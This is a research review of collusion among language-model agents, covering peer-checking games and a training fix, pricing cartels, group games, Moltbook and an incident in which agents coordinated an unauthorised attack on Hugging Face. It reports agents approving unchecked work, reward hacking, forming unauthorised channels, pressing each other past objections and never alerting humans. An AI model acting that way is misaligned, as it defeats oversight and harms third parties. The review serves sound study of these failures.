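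The result supports a narrower claim than Cahyono's conclusion that removing the cause ends collusion. According to the experiment's settings, delivery of the log was scripted, so Alice apparently did not have to insist on seeing it. Luo and colleagues also tested a version in which agents could send the whole log but had to do so themselves. Qwen3.6-27B agents without special training accepted without a complete log in 47.5% of verdicts. Some of these agents had received the log with minor formatting changes, but the figure was still 35% under a more lenient check. Letting agents share the evidence makes honest checking possible, but they may still not share it.

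### Training agents to keep the rule

PROVE changes the agents without changing the game. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B with a separate reward based on whether the log had arrived, while the agents continued to see the original rewards and feedback.

| Situation | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log received, work wrong | −1 | +1 |
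| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

The probability $p$ no longer matters, because without the log, rejecting always earns more than accepting, even if the partner is almost certain to be right. With the log, a correct verdict earns 1 point, so an agent that rejected everything would miss out on reward. A program checks whether the log arrived by searching for its text in the partner's messages, so the agents cannot persuade a judge that a summary was enough.

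The method also rewards each type of output differently. A verdict gets the reward in the table, and a message gets the average reward of both agents' verdicts, because it affects what both can check. A reflection gets the reward of the agent's next verdict, since the lesson would take effect there. RetroAgent instead rewarded reflections based on whether the agent had predicted its own success. Each step in the agent's own task earns +1 if the agent's final answer is correct and −1 otherwise.

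Luo and colleagues used GRPO, which normally gives each attempt a single score and compares it with other attempts at the same task. If one pair colludes once and another colludes twice, the first pair's attempt gets the better score, so training would make all its outputs more likely, including its one unsupported acceptance. PROVE compares each verdict only with the verdicts the same agent gave in the same episode of other attempts. The unsupported acceptance then counts against the agent even when the rest of the attempt was good.

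Training took 192 interactions of six episodes each and changed only a small set of added weights. On ten new task sequences of ten episodes each, the share of collusive episodes fell from 65.0% to 1.0%. The share of verdicts that accepted without the log fell from 72.5% to 5.5%, so the improvement wasn't due to just one agent in each pair refusing to accept without it. Agents solved 87.0% of their tasks both before and after training.

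Rewarding the task steps helped preserve that ability. Luo and colleagues trained a version without those rewards and compared it with the full method after four of the twelve training rounds. On six-episode runs, the full method had 8.3% collusion and 86.7% task success, while the version without the rewards had 25.0% collusion and 80.8% task success.

### What the training changed

The trained agents still wrote reflections. Because they kept rejecting, they received more than three times as many messages as before saying that their rejections were wrong. The table compares what happened after this feedback.

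| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection loosened the rule | 78% | 32% |
| Agent accepted after such a reflection | 72% | 9% |

The larger change was that the agents could write that the rule should be flexible and then follow it anyway. On the same task sequence as in the earlier example, the trained agent responded to the same feedback by planning to ask for the log in smaller pieces. That plan could not work within the message limit, but the agent kept rejecting the other agent's work.

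The one remaining collusive episode followed the earlier pattern. After seven rejections, nearly all marked wrong, an agent considered whether to "simply accept her task if she accepts mine". It did so in the next episode, then went back to rejecting.

When the complete log arrived, the trained agents accepted about 92% of the time, as before, so they had not simply learned to reject everything. But training improved compliance much more than fault-finding, and agents that insisted on seeing the evidence could still misjudge it. Luo and colleagues report that the share of faulty work rejected rose from 25.0% to 70.4%, but this includes the restricted game, in which an agent can catch every fault by rejecting everything. Their counts imply that, where agents could send the log, untrained agents accepted 18 of 26 faulty answers and trained agents accepted 15 of 28.

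### Transfer tests

The training used one wording of the rule and one message limit. Luo and colleagues changed each in turn and tested the same agents without further training.

| Setting, six episodes | Collusion before training | Collusion after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded rule | 51.7% | 0.0% |
| Messages of up to 100 characters | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| Messages of up to 400 characters | 51.7% | 1.7% |

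The agents also kept to the rule beyond the six episodes of their training runs. In episodes 7 to 10 of the main test, 2.5% of episodes were collusive, compared with 97.5% for untrained agents. These changes show that the agents learned more than one sentence or one message length. But the tasks, roles and kind of evidence stayed the same throughout, so the results don't show that the agents would refuse to approve code before its tests had passed, or follow another checking rule.

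A further test paired a trained agent with an untrained one. The trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, close to its rate when paired with another trained agent. The untrained agent did so in 69.0% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% when both agents were untrained. Training one agent therefore reduced this behavior in that agent but did not correct it in its partner.

This result also helps to distinguish mutual adaptation from two agents separately learning the same lesson. The untrained agent learned to accept almost as often when its partner rarely accepted. In this model, most of what looks like a joint habit comes from each agent's own response to the reward. Cahyono's results show more influence between partners in some models. After the reward stopped, Gemini agents accepted without the log in 56% of their verdicts when paired with a newcomer that always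 rejected, compared with 100% with their former partner.

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, found that a teammate's example had a modest influence on whether agents cheated. They gave 420 teams coding tasks in which one test contradicted the written instructions, so an agent could pass every test only by cheating. Agents cheated in 66.2% of cases when a scripted teammate admitted to cheating, 55.7% when it said that it had reported the problem, and 62.9% when it stayed silent. Compared with silence, the honest example changed the raw rate more than the dishonest one, though neither affected models that almost always or almost never cheated. The teammate spoke once and did not learn, so the experiment tests influence in only one direction.

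### Whether accepting a summary is a sensible response

Oddly, the game requires agents to judge work when the evidence they need cannot reach them. If a manager asked a colleague for a document that nobody could send, then marked the colleague wrong for refusing to sign without it, many people would conclude that the manager did not want the document. On this view, agents that accept summaries have correctly worked out what the game rewards, and calling the result collusion blames them for a badly designed rule.

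Cahyono accepts part of this objection. He considers the first acceptances a reasonable adaptation, but sees a problem when agents keep accepting after learning that the reward has stopped, and when they do so with a new partner. This reply is only partly convincing, because the rule was just as hard to satisfy after the reward stopped. An agent that had come to regard summaries as good evidence had no new reason to stop doing so.

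The pairs that never received a reward faced the same rule and message limit, and the two agents in a pair never both accepted. Without the reward, these models understood that missing evidence meant rejection. Agents could also follow the rule in every episode, because rejecting always complied with it, and their instructions told them to seek reward only within the rule.

Accepting summaries also did not serve the rule's purpose. Luo and colleagues' figures imply that untrained agents in the restricted game accepted 124 of 174 correct answers (71%) and 21 of 26 faulty ones (81%). With only 26 faulty answers, the difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the summaries helped agents tell good work from bad. Agents were usually right to accept an answer only because most answers were correct.

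The objection is stronger as a criticism of the choices the agents had. Under the rule, "reject" means that the evidence is missing, but the scoring treats it as a judgment that the work is wrong. Agents had no way to answer that they couldn't verify the work but that it might well be correct.

Experiments with other impossible tasks suggest that clear priorities and an acceptable way to stop make a large difference. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, used the same kind of coding task with a contradictory test. Two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of attempts and Gemini 3.6 Flash in all of them. The researchers then told the agents that the written instructions took priority over the test, and that they should leave the test failing and explain why. With this guidance, there was no cheating in 280 attempts across seven models.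 The follow-up was unplanned, but the effect is large enough to take seriously.

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) found that a general policy and a tool for reporting problems were not enough to prevent cheating when agents had to install software that could not be installed properly. An explicit rule against faking the missing parts ended the cheating with GPT-5.6 Luna and reduced it to 2 of 16 runs with Qwen3.5-Plus. The paper concludes that agents also need a clear way to stop.

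The instructions in the peer-checking game already require agents to obey the rule, but they don't include a statement that a rejection marked wrong is acceptable. Adding that statement, or a third verdict for work an agent cannot verify, would be an easy way to test the objection. If collusion then disappeared, much of it would have come from confusion about priorities. If it continued, there would be stronger evidence that reward had overridden a clear rule.

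Cahyono's pilot tests also suggest that the agents had loosened one rule without becoming generally dishonest. An auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether they had received the complete log, and their partner lost 10 points if they honestly said no. Colluding agents had accepted in 50 of 60 verdicts, but none of them falsely said yes to the auditor. When Bob admitted that his answer might be wrong and asked for a favour, they accepted his wrong work in only 2 of 27 cases. They also followed a new rule that they could satisfy.

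### One family of games

All three papers on the game use the same environment and nearly the same prompts, so a quirk in the wording could affect all their results. The reward also conflicts directly with the rule in almost every episode. Reviewers at work often face a milder conflict, in which checking is possible but slow, and they may never learn whether their verdict was right. These conditions could weaken the lesson that drives collusion in the game, or let careless approval go unnoticed for longer.

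Even changing the task within the game affected the results. In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna pairs searching databases, the agents still colluded in 12 of 25 episodes after the reward ended without their knowledge. When they learned that the reward had stopped, they colluded in one of 25 (4%), compared with 56% on the code-checking tasks. Cahyono also tried two market games, but fresh agents did not start from competitive prices, so he couldn't distinguish lasting collusion from ordinary habit.

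Cahyono's main figures may overstate how persistent collusion is, because he selected pairs that had started to collude within ten episodes. Pairs that took longer might stop more easily. The agents also kept a complete transcript of their interactions, while many practical systems store short notes or retrieve only a few past records. Those systems might lose the rewarded episodes sooner, or they might keep the conclusion that a summary is enough and discard the rule it replaced.

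These experiments also test only pairs of agents. Luo and colleagues cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which involved hundreds of agents, as a reason to study collusion, but they did not test their method on a larger group. In such a group, a trained reviewer might catch bad work that other agents had approved. Agents might also learn to send their work to a more lenient reviewer, so that the trained reviewer never sees it.

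## Experiments with markets and groups of agents

Agents that approve each other's unchecked work harm whoever relies on it. In a market, sellers can harm customers without exchanging a message, because each can see and react to the other's prices.

### A market with two sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two agents set prices for competing products over 300 periods. They revised the paper in August 2026 and added a newer model. Each unit costs its seller 1 to make. If the sellers charge $p_1$ and $p_2$, seller $i$ sells

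$$q_i = 100 \times \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{1 + e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}}$$

units and earns $(p_i - 1)\,q_i$. The cheaper seller sells more, but some customers stay with the other one and some buy nothing.

At the competitive price of 1.47, neither seller can gain by changing its price alone, and each earns about 22 per period. At the monopoly price of 1.92, which a single owner of both firms would choose, each earns about 34. But if one seller charges 1.92, the formula implies that the other can earn about 41 by charging 1.66, which leaves the first with about 20. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both sellers earn more if they cooperate than if they compete, but each has an incentive to undercut the other.

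The agents didn't know this formula and could not send messages. Nobody told them that their rival was a program. Before each decision, an agent read up to 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profits. It also read the "plans and insights" it had written in the previous period, its only other memory. Its main instruction was to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperating.

Fish and colleagues ran the market with GPT-4 agents 21 times under each of two instructions. P1 warned against actions that "undermine profitability". P2 encouraged risky experiments and stated that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both. With P2 they averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods, and with P1 they were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price. When asked, the P1 agents correctly answered that undercutting sells more,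 so P2 probably made this fact more prominent rather than adding new information.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 runs with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, and average profit was about 43% of the way. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) used DeepSeek-V3.1 and found that the effect of wording carried over better than the high prices did. Prices were again higher with P1 than with P2, and P1 prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs, but the average price with P2 was below the competitive level.

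### Fear of price wars

Economists say that rivals who never talk can keep prices high because each expects the other to punish undercutting with price cuts of its own. Fish and colleagues looked for this reasoning in the agents' plans. Of the 88,419 sentences in those plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one, and more of them came from P1 agents.

To test whether such sentences affect prices, the researchers returned to early periods of finished runs. They replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights and let it choose again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average. A sentence about undercutting, inserted the same way, lowered the price by 0.038. Erasing the insights can't explain both a rise and a fall, so this is good evidence that an agent's notes influence its prices. Few experiments on reflection test the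 content of a note this directly.

The effect is modest, about 5% of the monopoly price's margin over cost, though it was measured on only one decision. The price-war sentence had a larger effect on P2 agents (0.058) than on P1 agents (0.020), perhaps because P1 agents were already avoiding price cuts without writing about them.

The evidence that agents punish each other is weaker. With P1, after one seller cut its price by 0.10, the other cut its own by about 0.01 on average, and this response faded over several periods. With P2, the response was about a fifth as large. According to the demand formula, a seller that undercut the monopoly price would lose only about a third of its gain to a response the size of P1's. A large cut might provoke a stronger reaction than this average suggests, but if it doesn't, the agents passed up price cuts that would have been profitable.

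Fish and colleagues told P2-style agents that earlier profit was always better than later profit. This should have weakened the threat of punishment, but the average price stayed at about 1.69, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often.

### More than two sellers

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that such high prices depend on conditions that real markets often lack. They used the same demand formula with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model small enough to run locally, and ran each kind of market ten times. They told the agents to be patient, valuing profit in each round at 95% of the same profit one round earlier.

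A run ended when all prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. The last two columns of the table follow from the demand formula, extended to more sellers.

| Sellers | Rounds until the run ended | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 |
| 3 | 208 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 542 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 |
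| 5 | no agreement in 1,000 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 |

Agreement clearly became harder with more sellers, but prices did not simply fall. Three sellers reached the full monopoly price, while two did not.

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion fails with five sellers, whose prices they put only 3% above the competitive level. But they compare every market with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price for five is about 1.31, so the reported price of 1.51 was about 15% above it, even though the sellers never settled on a common price. The 1.51 is also the lowest of the five prices in the last round, averaged over the runs, so most customers would have faced higher prices.

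Nor does a lack of incentive explain the failure to agree. Suppose sellers charge the monopoly price until one undercuts, and then charge the competitive price forever. Let $\pi_M$ be a seller's profit at the monopoly price, $\pi_D$ its profit from undercutting once, and $\pi_C$ its profit at the competitive price. Staying at the monopoly price pays if the weight $\delta$ that a seller puts on the next round satisfies

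$$\delta \ge \frac{\pi_D - \pi_M}{\pi_D - \pi_C}$$

This comes to about 0.39 with two sellers and 0.62 with five, both far below the 0.95 in the agents' instructions. Five patient sellers could therefore have sustained the monopoly price if they had reached it. Their notes suggest they had trouble predicting one another, and several expressed a fear of being undercut.

### Sellers that differ

Keppo and colleagues also paired different kinds of sellers. They told one kind, the myopic agent, to focus only on the current round. Another kind used Q-learning, an older method in which a program learns by trial and error which price earns the most after each pair of previous prices.

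| Pair | Average price | Rounds until the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 195 |
| Two myopic agents | 1.47 | 159 |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 141 |
| Both patient, one unable to see its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 151 |
| Patient agent with a Q-learner that had stopped learning | 1.51 | no agreement |
| Patient agent with a Q-learner that was still learning | 1.58 | no agreement |
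| Patient 32-billion-parameter model with a patient 14-billion-parameter one | 1.78 | 458 |

Keppo and colleagues attribute the lower prices to the differences between the sellers, but the comparisons don't establish that. The price for one patient and one myopic seller is close to the midpoint between the price for two patient sellers and the price for two myopic ones. Replacing a patient seller with a myopic one would lower prices even if the difference between them had no effect itself. The experiment also had no pair in which neither seller saw the other's past prices, so it can't separate the effect of unequal information from the effect of less information.

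The experiment also shows why agreement on a price is a poor measure of harm. Two myopic agents quickly agreed on the competitive price, while an agent and a Q-learner never agreed on a price but still charged more than the competitive one.

Results with GPT-5-mini, a newer commercial model, give further reason for caution. Two patient agents charged an average of 2.31, well above the monopoly price, and lost so many customers that each would have earned only about 24 per round, hardly more than under competition. One patient and one myopic agent charged an average of 2.00. Keppo and colleagues count this as weaker collusion because the price is lower, but at that price each seller would earn about 33, close to the monopoly profit. With this model, mixing patience levels may have made overpricing more profitable.

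Two myopic GPT-5-mini agents erred in the opposite direction by charging 1.05, barely above cost, although either could have earned much more by raising its price. Some prices in these experiments may reflect a model's poor grasp of the market as much as its strategy towards a rival.

### What a seller sees

In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (October 2026), Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues varied the information that agents received. Some agents read the full record of recent periods, including the rival's prices, and chose a price every period. Others read only a summary of their own results. Every 25 or 50 periods, these agents assigned a probability to each price, and a program drew prices using those probabilities.

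The researchers tested both designs in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer, so competition should push prices down almost to cost. Pairs of full-record agents kept prices high, leaving consumers only 15% of the surplus (the total gain from trade). Pairs of summary agents moved to competitive prices, which left consumers with 95%.

To find the cause, Bichler and colleagues changed the full-record design one feature at a time in a market like Fish and colleagues'. Prices stayed at the monopoly level when agents listed probabilities instead of naming a price. Hiding the rival's prices from both agents, or replacing the record with a summary, cut the excess over the competitive price by about half. Prices fell even when both agents had less information, a comparison that Keppo and colleagues lacked. Each version had only five runs, and results varied widely between them, so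 the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

But hiding prices does not always protect customers. In one market, a full-record agent competed with an agent that read summaries every period. When both could see the other's prices, the full-record agent stayed at the highest allowed price, 0.36. Its rival matched that price or charged slightly less, and took 66% of the profit. When the rival could not see the full-record agent's prices, it still learned from its own sales that high prices worked. Prices then moved in cycles and averaged 0.26, far above the competitive level. These were single runs with Gemini 3 Flash, so they show only that such patterns can occur.

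In the runs with larger groups, three full-record agents kept undercutting each other and ended at an average price of 0.26, while four settled at the 0.36 ceiling from period 74. Adding sellers therefore does not guarantee lower prices.

Garra tested remedies in September 2026. A warning in the agents' instructions lowered prices but left some above the competitive level. Charging agents for expected legal damages brought P1 prices close to that level. Adding a third seller that set prices at random had the largest effect and pushed prices below the benchmark for that market. In Keppo and colleagues' test, by contrast, telling GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion cut their price to about 1.04, which would leave each seller a profit of about 2 per round. This isn't a practical remedy, because no business would keep the instruction for long.

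### Eight agents and a threshold

In the pricing experiments, one seller can undercut the rest at any time. In the eight-agent game of Han and colleagues, colluding is worthwhile only if enough agents join. The game's tipping point is worked out in the section on theory. Copies of Qwen3-8B played the game for three rounds, in versions that required two, four, six or eight colluders.

The researchers also trained two versions of the model not to collude, one with GRPO and one with DPO, a method that teaches a model to prefer one of two example answers. When four colluders were needed, the untrained agents colluded in 76.8% of decisions, the DPO agents in 57.1% and the GRPO agents in 35.7%. Collusion among the trained agents rose again in later rounds.

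These percentages correspond exactly to 43, 32 and 20 decisions out of 56, which is one round of eight agents in each of the seven settings Han and colleagues wrote. The initial improvement was therefore measured in the same settings that supplied the training examples, and it still did not last three rounds.

When six or eight colluders were needed, collusion declined instead, often to almost nothing by the last round. If each agent colludes independently with a probability of 35.7%, at least four of the eight will do so in 31% of games, at least six in 3%, and all eight almost never. So the first attempt usually fails when the threshold is high, and the agents see in the shared history that abstaining earned more. With a low threshold, the first attempt often succeeds, and seeing this in the history encourages the others to join.

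The agents learned from results in both cases, so the high threshold did not make them more principled. They might not have seen the choice as collusion. In the run that Han and colleagues describe in detail, the agents reason about whether to share or withhold information.

Training worked better in another of their group experiments. Eight agents bargained over a number for six rounds, with some assigned to push it up and the rest to push it down. Untrained Qwen3-4B-Thinking agents and GPT-4.1-mini agents increasingly made proposals that went against their role or left the number unchanged. DPO-trained agents rarely did so in any round. However, the rule in this game was an assigned role, and leaving the number unchanged may sometimes have been a reasonable compromise.

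### How a group settles on a name

Groups can also develop shared habits that no agent proposed and that break no rule. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, studied this with the naming game. Agents meet in pairs, and each picks a name from the same list. They gain points if the names match and lose points otherwise. Each agent remembers only its own recent meetings and doesn't know it belongs to a larger group. Even so, populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of each of three Llama models settled on a single name.

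Some names won far more often than others, even when agents with no history chose among them evenly. A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose there are two names, A and B, and each agent remembers its last two partners. If both used the same name, the agent uses it too. If they used different names, it picks A with probability $h$. When a share $x$ of the group uses A, the share in the next round is

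$$x' = x^2 + 2x(1-x)h = x + (2h-1)\,x(1-x)$$

If $h$ is 50%, A's share stays the same on average. If $h$ is 55%, A grows from half the group to 90% in about 22 rounds. A test of agents with empty memories would miss this bias, because they would still choose A and B equally often. The bias appears only in how agents respond to mixed experience, and repeated meetings amplify it. Testing each agent alone before use can therefore fail to predict what a group of them will do.

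Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used a different name, whatever their partners did. A large enough committed minority could overturn the group's convention. Suppose each ordinary agent now uses the name that most of its last three partners used. If a share $c$ of the group is committed to the new name and a share $y$ currently uses it, then

$$y' = c + (1-c)(3y^2 - 2y^3)$$

The new name spreads to everyone if $c$ is above one-ninth, or about 11%, and stalls before reaching a quarter of the group if $c$ is below that. One-ninth is only an illustration, because the minority needed in the experiments depended heavily on the model and on the convention being replaced. An operator could use the same mechanism to correct a bad habit in a group, but a few compromised agents could also use it to spread one.

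### Cooperation over generations

Agents' ability to adapt to one another can cause harm, as in the evidence so far, but it can also support useful cooperation. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), mentioned in the section on theory, used a donor game. In each round, agents meet in pairs, and one agent in each pair decides how much of its resources to give to the other, which receives twice that amount. If every donor gives half of what it has, the group's total grows by about a quarter per round.

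At the end of each generation, the half of the group with the most resources survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after seeing the survivors' strategies. This selection could easily destroy the cooperation, because an agent that gives nothing keeps more for itself. But donors could see how their partner had treated others. A strategy that gives generously to generous partners and little to the rest can then do well, because selfish agents receive less.

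Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents ended with the most resources on average, followed by groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents and then GPT-4o agents. When donors could spend resources to punish a partner, the Claude groups did even better, but the other groups did not benefit. Results also varied between runs of the same model, so the first generation's strategies may matter a great deal. All three models are from 2024, so their ranking is weak evidence about current models.

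### Shared training or learning from each other

Agents built on the same model can behave alike without having influenced each other. In the first round of Han and colleagues' game, for example, agents had no history to learn from, so any collusion came from the model and its instructions. Interaction could explain only the change over later rounds.

Changing an agent's partner is a better test of whether the agent responds to its partner than watching two copies become more alike. Fish and colleagues paired an agent given instruction P1 with one given instruction P2. The P1 agent charged less than it did against another P1 agent, so its price depended partly on its rival's behaviour. The P2 agent charged less than the P1 agent and earned more. If firms in such markets copied the more profitable instruction, they might abandon P1 and prices could fall.

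Bichler and colleagues paired their full-record agent with other kinds of pricing program. One raised its price after a sale and lowered it after a period without one. From the third period the agent matched this program's price, so both made sales and the price kept rising until it reached the ceiling in period 21. Another program, a learning algorithm called coin betting, used the agent's past prices to calculate what each of its own possible prices would have earned. It priced slightly below the agent's high prices and took 71% of the profit over 300 periods. The agent gave up its high price after about 200 periods. The climb to the ceiling comes from a single run, but the two cases suggest that an agent can learn to keep prices high with a partner that isn't a language model, and can stop when doing so isn't profitable.

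Shared training may still make agreement easier. Keppo and colleagues found that a large and a small model reached almost the same price as two large ones, and they present this as evidence that unequal ability does not prevent collusion. But both the large and the small model had learned from the reasoning of the same larger model, DeepSeek-R1, so they may have reasoned similarly about price wars from the start. Pairing models of different sizes from separate developers would test this. Pairing an agent with a replay of another seller's past prices would also test it, by showing how much of the agent's behaviour remains when the rival cannot respond.

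## Observations of agents in use and incident reports

Researchers can pair an agent with a replay of its rival only when they control the rival, and they don't choose the partners that agents meet in use. Watching agents in use can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for, in groups far larger than the eight agents in Han and colleagues' game. But observers usually have no comparison group of agents that did the same work alone. They often don't know what instructions each agent received, and on a public website they can't be sure that an agent decided what to post.

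Two cases from 2026 show how much our understanding of agents in use depends on the available records. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers could see only public posts. After agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July, investigators could also read the agents' instructions and reasoning.

### Moltbook's first days

Moltbook opened in late January 2026. Like Reddit, it has posts, comments, votes and communities for particular topics. People can't post directly, but they can run an agent and tell it what to write. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) analysed a nine-day archive covering 27,269 agents, 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments.

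Moltbook's agents reportedly developed governance, economies and organised religion within three to five days. The evidence is mostly keyword counts, with about 100,000 mentions each of governance and the economy. These counts don't show whether the agents had working institutions or only talked about them. Language models are also trained on many accounts of people founding communities, so the agents could produce this talk without learning anything from each other. Crustafarianism, a religion that Wang and colleagues used as an example of lost contact with reality, had 153 posts and 51 subscribers. Almost half of Moltbook's communities became inactive within an hour of their creation.

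Trends over time are also hard to interpret. Average sentiment, on a scale where higher means more positive, fell from 0.62 to about 0.10 within 48 hours, while the site was growing from 149 agents to more than 27,000. Agents could have become more negative toward each other, or newcomers could have been less positive from the start. For example, if the first 149 agents kept posting at 0.62, 10,000 newcomers averaged 0.10, and all of them posted equally often, the overall average would be about 0.11 even though no agent had changed.

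People were clearly involved in much of the activity. It peaked during North American and European business hours, which suggests that owners were prompting their agents. Zhang and colleagues also found signs of coordination, such as duplicate posts and numbered names, in 13.7% of the agents. One operation made 2,411 posts with the same message about creating crypto tokens, using 136 names.

### Replies on Moltbook

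Two agents can adapt to each other in a thread only if one posts, the other comments, the first replies, and the second responds to that reply. Only 0.09% of the comments in the archive, or about 310, were that deep, and none was more than four levels down. Of the 148,273 pairs of agents that interacted, 4.1% replied to each other. Most agents commented once and moved on, so the threads provide very little evidence of mutual adaptation.

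The exact figures are less certain. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) collected 2.2 million comments from the first 12 days by fetching every post's full comment tree, and found threads up to 31 levels deep. Three more days are unlikely to explain a sixfold difference in comments, so the first archive probably missed many. Missing comments would also lower the measured reciprocity. If two agents reply to each other once and an archive has a 50% chance of including each reply, it will show the exchange as mutual only a quarter of the time. Both groups agree, though, that the great majority of comments replied directly to a post.

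Agents could also influence each other without replying, by imitating popular posts. Brach and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents shifted their writing towards what had attracted upvotes. That would be real adaptation to a group, but the votes are an unreliable measure of what the agents liked. The top post in Zhang and colleagues' archive had 730,718 upvotes, about 27 times the number of agents in the archive, and one agent had published code that exploited a flaw in the voting system.

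A longer record shows little sign of a growing shared negative attitude toward humans. Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Agents Represent Humans*, used an archive exported in April with 103,408 agents. They had GPT-5.1 label sentences that made general claims about humans, most often about human competence. The negative share stayed at about 40% to 46% across ten-day periods. If agents had been teaching each other contempt for people, that share should have risen, unless new arrivals hid the trend. Xu and colleagues also found little consistent evidence that regulars got a warmer reception than outsiders, as is common in human communities.

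### Training a model on Moltbook's posts

Text from Moltbook could have a lasting effect if developers train later models on it. Brach and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the posts at three training strengths. They then measured how often the model chose the true answer on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They repeated the training with the same amount of Reddit text.

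| Strength of training | Trained on Moltbook | Trained on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Low | 23.1% | 20.9% |
| Medium | 21.2% | 21.3% |
| High | 18.7% | 21.4% |

Most of the fall in truthfulness from 36.6% to 18.7% seems to come from training on social-media posts of any kind, rather than on text from a society of agents in particular, because training on Reddit posts had a similar effect. The models trained on Moltbook did worse at the highest strength and those trained on Reddit did worse at the lowest, but both differences are small enough to be chance.

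This change is lasting, but the researchers produced it themselves, so it doesn't show that any agent on Moltbook changed permanently. The Reddit posts did about as much harm, so the result also doesn't support the claim that closed societies of agents lose their safety.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a test program through one specified weakness. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in a service that all the agents used to install software. Others answered. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

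*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

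The attack resulted from a mistaken belief about scoring. The agents had found a way to produce the answers to their tasks without doing the work. They concluded from the paper on ExploitGym that the scorer would inspect their records and reject answers obtained that way. Many hoped to find information about the scorer at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not inspect the records, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

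The 1,200 agents were not a random sample. OpenAI reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part. The participation figures therefore can't be applied to agents in general.

### How the agents influenced one another

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and private reasoning. These often showed what an agent had read before it acted, which nobody could see on Moltbook.

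The timing is strong evidence that the agents influenced one another. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, about 20% were taking part in it when one agent confirmed an early success. The share then rose quickly to more than 90% as hundreds of agents dropped other projects, though some may have joined only briefly.

Wijk and colleagues used a model to label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons, and the table shows some of the reasons given.

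| Reason in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared access or credentials | 66 |
| Follow an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists agents adopting goals from one another as one of four patterns behind the incident. The others are reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks and unauthorised communication. In one example, an agent paused after recognising that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

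The table suggests that much of this was a change of method. Almost all of the 100 agents still wanted to beat the scorer, and the board gave them a new way to try. Many knew the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Its peers' behaviour helped it override an objection, but the goal of completing its own task came from its instructions and training.

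Adopted goals are easier to see when helping the group could make an agent fail its own task. Some agents volunteered for experiments that might end their runs but would give others information about the scorer. One agent promised to do this, then tried to put it off. Another pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that it had already lost its chance of a good score and could help hundreds of others. The first agent decided to go ahead, although the investigators did not confirm that it did. Even in this case, the agent may have believed that it was giving up very little.

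Agents could also restrain each other. One asked the board whether to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea. It had treated the board as an authority that could forbid actions as well as approve them. None of the agents alerted a person, and the investigators found only three to six transcripts in which an agent considered doing so.

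Similar behaviour was not always a sign of influence. On 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox on the board, and nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. Personal mailboxes then began to spread, and one agent's transcript shows it inspecting another's mailbox and deciding to copy the design. Someone who saw only the finished board might have counted both the second agent's mailbox and the later copy as imitation.

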